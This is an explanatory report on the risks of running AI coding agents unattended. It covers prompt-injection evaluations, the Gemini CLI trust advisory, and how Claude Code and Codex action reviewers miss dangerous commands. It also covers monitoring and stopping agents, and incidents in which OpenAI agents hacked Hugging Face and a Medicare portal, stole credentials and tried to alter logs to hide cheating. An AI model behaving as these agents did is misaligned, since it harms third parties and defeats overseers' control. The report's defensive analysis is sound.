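| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In one attack, the instruction file told the reviewer not to comment on a certain kind of comparison in security code. Claude then missed a planted security flaw that it had reported in a run without the file. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't stop this attack, because the attack only requires the agent to leave something out of its review.

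The results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 suggest that a model can learn to resist instruction files too. But the researchers ran each attack only five times, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 43% per run. Training the model would not help against a setting that the framework carries out without input from the model.

### The Gemini CLI advisory

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry dated 24 April in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes two errors in the agent's safety settings and rates their severity 10.0 out of 10. An attacker could have run their own programs on an affected system without an account there or any action from its user. The score measures how serious an attack could be, not whether anyone carried one out.

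The first error was that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the working folder in headless mode, possibly to keep jobs from stalling at a question nobody could answer. In interactive mode, a developer had to trust a folder explicitly before Gemini CLI would load configuration from it. The check therefore protected developers, who mostly open projects they know, but not jobs that open strangers' pull requests. A malicious settings file in an automatically trusted folder could cause the attacker's code to run on the machine. Claude Code skips a similar trust dialog in non-interactive runs.

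The second error involved `--yolo`, an option that skips approvals. Users could list the commands the agent was allowed to run, but Gemini CLI ignored the details of this list when `--yolo` was on. A list that allowed only `echo`, which prints text, then allowed every command. An operator could follow Google's advice to use a strict list for jobs that sort issues from the public and still be unprotected.

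An attacker could exploit the first error without influencing the model, because Gemini CLI loaded the settings itself. To exploit the second, an attacker had to get the model to generate a harmful command.

Version 0.39.1 corrected both. Headless mode now requires explicit trust, as interactive mode does, and `--yolo` respects the list of permitted commands. Existing pipelines that relied on automatic trust stop loading the folder's settings until somebody updates the pipeline, and some that relied on the list being ignored "may fail silently".

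For example, suppose a team's list allows only `echo`, but its nightly job has always run the tests too. After the upgrade, Gemini CLI refuses to run the tests. If the job still finishes normally, the team may believe the code passed. The change could also surprise teams because Google's ready-made GitHub job installs the newest version by default. Teams that had pinned an older version in their settings kept their pipelines working but remained vulnerable.

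An operator can restore trust by setting one environment variable. According to the advisory, operators should first follow Google's security guidance if their jobs handle strangers' text, but a team hurrying to repair a broken pipeline might skip that step and return to the old behaviour. The variable also applies no matter who wrote the text, and the same job may process a colleague's branch in the morning and a stranger's in the afternoon.

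### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Even when the framework handles configuration safely, the agent still has to read issues and emails, and its safety depends largely on whether it resists the instructions in them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this and published the results in its August announcement about auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

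| Model and permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The two GPT-5.6 Sol rates correspond to 137 successes in 720 attempts without Auto-review and 42 in 720 with it, a reduction of more than two thirds. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode reduced this to zero, but a difference of two could easily be chance. The Claude results are therefore strong evidence about the models themselves but weak evidence about how much auto mode adds.

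The comparison between companies also needs care, because Anthropic paid for the test. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser in the same way, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI's models had higher attack success rates on browser tasks, so those safeguards might have narrowed the gap. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. But Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which might have made them more effective against other Claude models than against OpenAI's.

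OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones. The indirect rate fell to 0.21% with the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, supplied attacks for both the training and the tests, so attackers who work differently may succeed more often.

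Which model resists attacks better can also depend on the test. In OpenAI's tests, 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks from GitHub, Luna followed eight of them and Terra none.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

If the 720 attempts against one model were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.42%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 5% (0.9958⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

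The attempts weren't fully independent, because each scenario ran ten times and an attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same situation. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would rise to about 4.1%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between the earlier limit and 4.1%, and the true rate may be far below either.

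Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If somebody sends the web shop's agent 100 different attacks, each with a 0.42% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 34%. An unattended agent that answers every email may give an attacker 100 attempts in one night.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes benchmark figures showing that repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For Sonnet 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 5.9%. No attack succeeded against either model in the Trajectory Labs test, but these figures show that this result doesn't carry over to other sets of attacks.

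A zero success rate for attacks on one kind of task may also not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. Newer models have improved on these figures, but a company that moves its agent from code to a browser can't assume its old test results apply.

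The statistical limits also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but real attackers can study how an agent responds and revise their text. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), human testers found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red, which observes each response and tries again, succeeded against the same model in 84%.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation closely copied the live agent and let GPT-Red see the agent's tool calls, which an outside attacker might not be able to see.

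Independent researchers have since bypassed the protections in the Trajectory Labs comparison. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a prompt injection that worked against Claude Code's auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and against Codex's Auto-review with GPT-5.5. One demonstration can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a model with no failures in 720 attempts can still fail.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes another attack, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. The attack exploited the agent's surroundings, so better resistance to prompt injection might not have stopped it.

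OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI's models have since become much more resistant. When Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and said he wanted to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

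## Can an automated reviewer replace the missing approver?

An agent that resists planted instructions can still delete the wrong database while trying to help. In a coding session, a person might catch the mistake at a permission prompt. For runs without constant human approval, Anthropic and OpenAI offer a second model that decides in the person's place. This reviewer stops many dangerous commands, but it has to work out what the user authorised, and an unattended run often gives it little information about that.

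### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch two kinds of mistake. In the first, an overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find. In the second, an agent misjudges how much a wrong action could damage (its blast radius), for example by treating a shared system as a test copy. Anthropic's log of its own incidents includes attempted migrations against a production database.

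According to Anthropic's documentation, a tool call in auto mode goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Rules. Deny, ask and allow rules apply before the classifier. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit almost any program, such as one covering all shell commands, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review.
2. Exemptions. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory run without review. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, still go to the classifier.
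3. Fast check. The classifier receives everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. Slow check. If the fast check flags a call, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most calls never get this far.
5. Refusal. The agent receives the refusal as the call's result and can try another approach. Since version 2.1.208, most sessions give the agent only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation.

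The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds tool output, where an attacker's instructions would appear. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

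Anthropic has since expanded the classifier's input to include the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier also receives a report of whether there is any.

Withholding tool output prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. For example, a user might say "cancel my job" and the agent might try to cancel job abc123, with nothing in the classifier's input to show where that ID came from.

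The same limitation could affect the web shop's night job. Auto mode would suspend the shop's rule allowing all shell commands, so the database reset would reach the classifier, which blocks production migrations by default. But the job supplies the database's address through its environment, so the reset command might look the same as it does on the developer's laptop. The classifier would need some other sign that this database was live.

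### What Codex reviews

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex that depends more on the sandbox. The reviewer examines a shell command only if the agent asks to run it outside the sandbox. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review, so a command could empty the live database if the operator's sandbox allows connections to it.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
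|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | Most calls except reads, edits in the working directory and calls that a rule settles | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, most tool calls and `CLAUDE.md` | User messages, the agent's visible replies, relevant tool calls and their output |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
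| At the limit in a coding session | Permission prompts return | Codex aborts the turn |

Codex counts only recent refusals, so occasional mistakes by the reviewer don't add up over a long turn (the agent's work in response to one message from the user). In Claude Code, the total persists for the whole session until it reaches the limit, so these mistakes accumulate.

OpenAI's reviewer receives tool output, so it may have evidence that Anthropic's classifier lacks, such as a log line that names the live database. It is also more exposed to an attacker's text in that output. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks but rarely does so, according to OpenAI.

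*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely OpenAI's own use of Codex triggers a refusal. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who would not have been there in an unattended run.

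Many unattended Codex runs don't have this reviewer. Auto-review takes over requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, so under the approval setting `never`, OpenAI says, "there is nothing to review". OpenAI recommends this setting for non-interactive runs, so an operator who follows that advice relies on the sandbox alone.

### How many dangerous actions get through

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions the classifier blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

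| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the fast check had flagged. This tradeoff makes sense in a coding session, where a developer would soon turn off a reviewer that blocked one harmless command in twelve. For an overnight job, more false alarms might be acceptable if the reviewer missed fewer harmful deletions, but Anthropic doesn't describe a setting that skips the slow check.

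The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the published history of the code. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the vague request as permission. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions,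 but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

In a red-team exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, according to Anthropic's August announcement.

OpenAI's results look similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the harms that matter most for a live database. The researchers say the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block.

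The most discouraging result comes from an independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code 128 prompts about operating software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left the target, the blast radius or the level of risk vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

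Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often edited a state file instead, with the same effect. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues chose these tasks because they were ambiguous, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier's model and added many blocking rules since the test in April 2026. Still, the gap suggests that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user describes the task.

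### Danger that the command doesn't show

A clear request doesn't help if the command's text doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, but the project's build file defined `make migrate` so that it also deleted three tables, which the user had not agreed to and the command's text did not show.

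The researchers built 102 tasks of this kind and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the built-in classifier with their own system, Caper, the rate fell to 6.9%. Caper runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes and shows the reviewer a summary. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. This version of Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

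These numbers don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and an open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They also designed the tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. But a stronger classifier would have the same difficulty whenever two programs share a name and it can't examine what they do.

Caper would only partly solve the night job's problem. It can't restore anything outside the container, so it cuts off network access during the trial run. A reset aimed at the shop's live database would fail to connect, and the reviewer would learn only that the command had tried to connect. For the reviewer to see what the reset would delete, the operator would have to put a copy of the database inside the container.

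### What happens after 20 blocks

Claude Code limits repeated refusals so that an agent can't keep pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. In a long run, however, false alarms can reach the limit by themselves. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, the average number of reviewed harmless calls before the twentieth block is:

20 ÷ 0.004 = 5,000

An agent that makes one such call every ten seconds would reach the limit in about 14 hours on average. About two thirds of runs would reach it after 3,900 to 6,100 calls.

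The calculation assumes that every call has the same chance of a false alarm, that false alarms are independent, and that the agent attempts nothing dangerous. It also applies a rate measured on Anthropic's employees to someone else's job. If the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's test included calls that skip the classifier, the rate for reviewed calls would be higher than 0.4%, and the agent would reach the limit sooner. At the 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks, it would reach the limit after about 63 harmless reviewed calls.

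Under the same assumptions, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million calls. But an agent often retries a blocked action in a slightly different form, and the classifier may block that too. If each block had a 30% chance of being followed by another, three in a row would occur about once in 2,800 calls, and a long run would usually reach this limit before the limit of 20.

In a coding session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts when it reaches either limit, and auto mode resumes once the developer approves an action. When Anthropic first described auto mode, Claude Code terminated headless runs at this point because nobody was there to approve actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working without running the blocked action.

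The change makes long unattended jobs more practical because a few false alarms no longer end them. It also helps an agent that has taken a website offline and still has to restore it. But it also means that a misbehaving agent no longer has to stop. If the classifier missed each attempt at a dangerous action 17% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one attempt getting through would be 43% for three attempts and 98% for 20. These figures are likely too high, because real attempts aren't independent and the classifier will probably block similar commands for the same reason. Even so, an agent with no limit on attempts has more chances to find wording that the classifier allows.

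An operator can restore the limit. Anthropic's guide to headless runs says Claude Code can report each refusal as it happens, in a form other programs can read. A small script could count these reports and end the run after the third or the twentieth. It should also start the job's clean-up script.

### Whose consent counts when nobody is there

A user might have a legitimate reason for most of the harmful actions that auto mode blocks by default. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier always blocks a few actions, such as sending data outside the organisation, whatever the user says. It blocks other destructive actions unless an exception covers them or the user has asked for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't.

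This works best when a developer is there to clarify a vague request. In an unattended run, the text that counts as the user's message may come from a template or a stranger:

| Run | What the classifier receives as the user's message | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coding session | The developer's requests during the work | A request may be vague, but the developer can explain it |
| Scheduled job | The same template every night | The template is too vague to authorise tonight's repair, or authorises it when circumstances have changed |
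| Customer-facing agent | A customer's request | The customer can describe an action exactly without having the right to approve it |

The difficulties in the last two rows are inferred from Anthropic's rules. Nobody appears to have published a test of the classifier on either kind of run.

Suppose the web shop's template says "fix the failing database migration". The classifier shouldn't accept this as permission to empty the database, although its typical mistake is to accept such vague requests. The team could avoid the ambiguity by writing "if the migration fails, reset the database and run it again". But the template would then authorise the reset every night, even if somebody had changed the job's settings so that it connected to the live database.

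When an agent serves customers, a request like "Refund order 1182 in full" is as specific as "force-push this branch", but it comes from the person who gets the money. Claude Code withholds tool output from the classifier, so the classifier doesn't receive the order record that would show whether the customer is entitled to a refund. An operator can pass it selected facts through a hook, but it would be safer for the refund program to check the order itself and refuse any refund the shop's rules don't allow.

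Related evidence suggests that missing consent is a weakness. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or it knows too little about the environment. Claude Code also used to treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if a person had typed them. According to Anthropic's release notes, these messages can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode.

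Anthropic found a similar problem when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as its user message, so everything it does can look authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, while the user's request is still available for comparison. A script that starts a headless run also supplies the agent's instructions, but there is no earlier user request to compare them with.

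Vague instructions can also make the agent less careful. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some prompts stated what the agent was authorised to do. When the researchers removed that statement, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A thin template could therefore lead the agent to take dangerous actions more often, while leaving the classifier with less information for catching them.

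An operator can supply some of this information in advance. Claude Code accepts settings for a single run that describe, in ordinary language, which systems are production, which data is sensitive and which actions are never allowed. The operator has to include the marker `"$defaults"` in each list of new rules, because a list without it replaces Anthropic's built-in rules in that category. A deny rule is more reliable than a description for an action that must never happen.

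Instructions in `CLAUDE.md` may not carry over from a coding session to an unattended run. The classifier reads whatever part of that file the agent loads, so a rule such as "never force-push" normally guides both the agent and the classifier. But Anthropic recommends starting scripted runs with `--bare`, which skips `CLAUDE.md`, and plans to make this the default for headless runs. A team that keeps its safety rules in that file would lose them in these unattended runs unless it passed the same text another way.

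### Anthropic's case and its own exception

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be the default because it performed at least as well as manual approval on every measure the company tested, including its study of 1,053 testers. The announcement also describes accidents that the classifier prevented at Anthropic. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs.

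Some customers use auto mode for unsupervised work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes one of Nuro's overnight agents, which worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. At Gusto, a payroll software company, unattended jobs compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. These examples show that auto mode is practical for overnight work, but not how often such jobs go wrong, because Anthropic chose the customers for its own publicity.

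The same customers keep people involved where a mistake would be harder to reverse. A Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, with deny rules. The platform manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

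Anthropic's advice and its case for auto mode are compatible in a coding session, where a developer can switch modes before a risky step. An unattended run can't follow the advice because nobody is there to review. The overnight jobs Vorwerck describes mostly avoid this problem because they produce proposals and notes that people can read before acting on them. The web shop's night job changes a live database directly, and none of the published customer examples describes an unattended agent doing that.

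The comparison with inattentive people also matters less in an unattended run. If a team bypasses all permission checks overnight, auto mode would block many dangerous actions that now go through. But if the team uses Claude Code's default for headless runs, calls that need approval already fail. Switching to auto mode would then let the agent finish more work, but it would also allow some destructive commands that the default would have blocked.

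## How quickly is a failure noticed and stopped?

When a harmful action gets past every check, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and stops the agent. In a coding session, this is usually the developer, who watches the output and can interrupt with a keystroke, so a framework that provides little more than a transcript on the developer's disk can still appear supervised. When the agent runs unattended overnight, the framework writes the same transcript, but nobody is there to read it.

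### Recording, detecting, attributing and stopping

A developer at a keyboard does four jobs that an unattended run has to provide for separately:

| Job | Coding session | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what the agent did | The transcript, plus whatever the developer remembers | A complete log that the agent can't change |
| Detecting a problem | The developer notices an odd command or result | Alerts on single actions and on sequences |
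| Attributing it to an agent | Easy, because usually only one is running | A separate identity for each run, and a named owner |
| Stopping the agent | The developer interrupts it | Somebody on call, with a stop control outside the agent's reach |

A log of every tool call can still omit individual actions. The agent that deleted 48,218 files in September used a script, which a framework may record as a single call. Only the system that holds the files or the database can record each deletion, so an operator needs that system's log as well as the tool-call log, with the same run identifier in both.

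The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own logs. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes models that sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the copies that its graders and monitors received.

An alert on a single action suits a command that should never run, such as one that empties a live database. Other failures show only across several actions, such as thirty £40 refunds to the same card in one night, each of which would be routine on its own. A missing report can also be a warning. If the web shop's job normally finishes by 2:20 a.m. and hasn't reported by 3:00, an alert should go to the engineer on call.

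It is harder to trace a failure to one agent when agents share a password, because the database log then lists only the shared account. An engineer who can't tell which of fifty agents is deleting orders may have to stop all fifty.

Ending the agent's process may not end the harm. A database query or background script that the agent has already started can keep running, and the scheduler will start the job again the next night. The operator also needs to be able to revoke the agent's credentials and disable the schedule, from an account that those credentials can't access.

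### How damage grows with time

For a failure that repeats, a simple relation gives the size of the loss:

damage = rate of harmful actions × time until stopped × harm per action

The time it takes to stop a failure includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agent. Suppose the shop's agent starts deleting 50 customer records a second, and each costs £2 to rebuild. After ten seconds the damage is 50 × 10 × £2 = £1,000. Damage builds more slowly if the refund agent gets two of its 200 daily refunds wrong, at a cost of £50 each. After three weeks it is 2 × 21 × £50 = £2,100.

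| Time until stopped | Deleting records (20,000 in total) | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | £1,000 | Almost nothing |
| 5 minutes | £30,000 | Almost nothing |
| 30 minutes | £40,000 | About £2 |
| 1 day | £40,000 | £100 |
| 3 weeks | £40,000 | £2,100 |

The loss stops growing after 400 seconds because no records are left to delete. An engineer who responds in half an hour, which is a good response time at two in the morning, would be too late to save any records. A program that cuts off the agent after 100 deletions would limit the loss to about £200.

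For the refunds, a thorough check matters more than a fast alarm. A person who checks ten random refunds a day would take about ten days on average to find the first wrong one, by which time the shop would have lost about £1,000. A program that compares every refund with its order each night would find the error within a day.

The relation assumes a steady rate and equal harm per action. It also leaves out harm that continues after the agent stops, such as a thief using leaked addresses.

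Alerts help when harm builds up slowly enough for people or programs to respond, but they can't prevent harm that a single action completes. At PocketOS, the deletion of the founder's database took nine seconds, so even a perfect alert would only have told him about it sooner. Disclosures can also be irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but published them on a public GitHub page. OpenAI closed the page quickly, but several other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The operator needs a limit that applies before such an action runs, or a delay before it takes effect.

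### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a cybersecurity test, in which OpenAI was measuring what its models could do with some product safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet. The agents were not serving customers, but they ran unattended and reached another company's production systems. An operator who monitors only runs labelled "production" would not have monitored this one.

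OpenAI's report gives this sequence, in UTC:

- 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- 5 July. After agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it and shut it down. The tests resumed on 7 July with new restrictions.
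- 11 to 13 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July. Hugging Face announced the attack.
- 19 July. A new alert arrived at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.
- 20 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the responders on call identified the right test. The failure was the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The June decision and the response on 19 July fall outside that period, so OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for both.

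On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours after the alert to make the first stop. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but the theft shows why a monitor's credentials should be kept where the agent can't reach them. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

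Stopping one test didn't stop the model everywhere. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. It is now building a tool that can halt runs by workload, agent or type of test. A smaller company with a few scheduled agents could start by listing where each one runs and which credentials it uses.

Hugging Face was quicker to respond. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to a secondary account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That is about 163 an hour, so a response thirty minutes slower would have allowed about 80 more. The rate is rough because Hugging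 Face later corrected the duration, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know whose agents had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some passwords that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also recounts how this overlap led the companies to realise that they were investigating the same incident. Neither company had enough evidence on its own to identify the agents.

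### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer, nearly eight weeks, to discover that an agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The agent was researching medical spending in an internal test when it opened non-public files on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company had a record of the run throughout that time, but nobody had detected the problem in it.

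OpenAI then waited another month before telling the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, describes what happened next:

- 10 September, 2:42 a.m. in Australia. OpenAI emailed a mailbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- 11 September, 2:12 p.m. The agency's security team found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours later.
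- 15 September. The team confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The mailbox worked, but nobody was responsible for reading it immediately. An agent's alerts can also go unread for too long if they go to a shared inbox that the team opens only in the morning.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying people. He now thinks it is better to notify them even with partial information, and he agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says an investigation will examine why government systems missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government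 health portal*, 2026).

The delay probably added little to what the agent itself did. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records, deleted data or kept its access. But the vulnerability still existed in September, so somebody else could have used it during the 83 days between the breach and the email. Stopping an agent doesn't prevent others from using the same weakness, which the owner of the affected system can't repair without knowing about it.

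OpenAI is still searching its records for similar cases. Two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it hadn't established the full scope of its agents' activity, according to two people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June.

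### Monitoring a whole sequence

On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model that had posted results on GitHub. OpenAI had paused access to the model after it took unwanted actions during limited internal use that tests before deployment hadn't revealed. The company concluded that checking one action at a time wasn't enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something the user wouldn't approve.

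OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole session as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is evading a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and by 20 July, several weeks later, had observed no serious evasion.

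This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates and chose the situations from failures it already knew about. One miss that it rated as minor was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on a machine. The command timed out before it took effect. The same command could have taken the shop offline if the model had run it on the shop's web server.

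The monitoring also didn't cover every run. According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as the tests. The company says its current monitoring, which covers more runs, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

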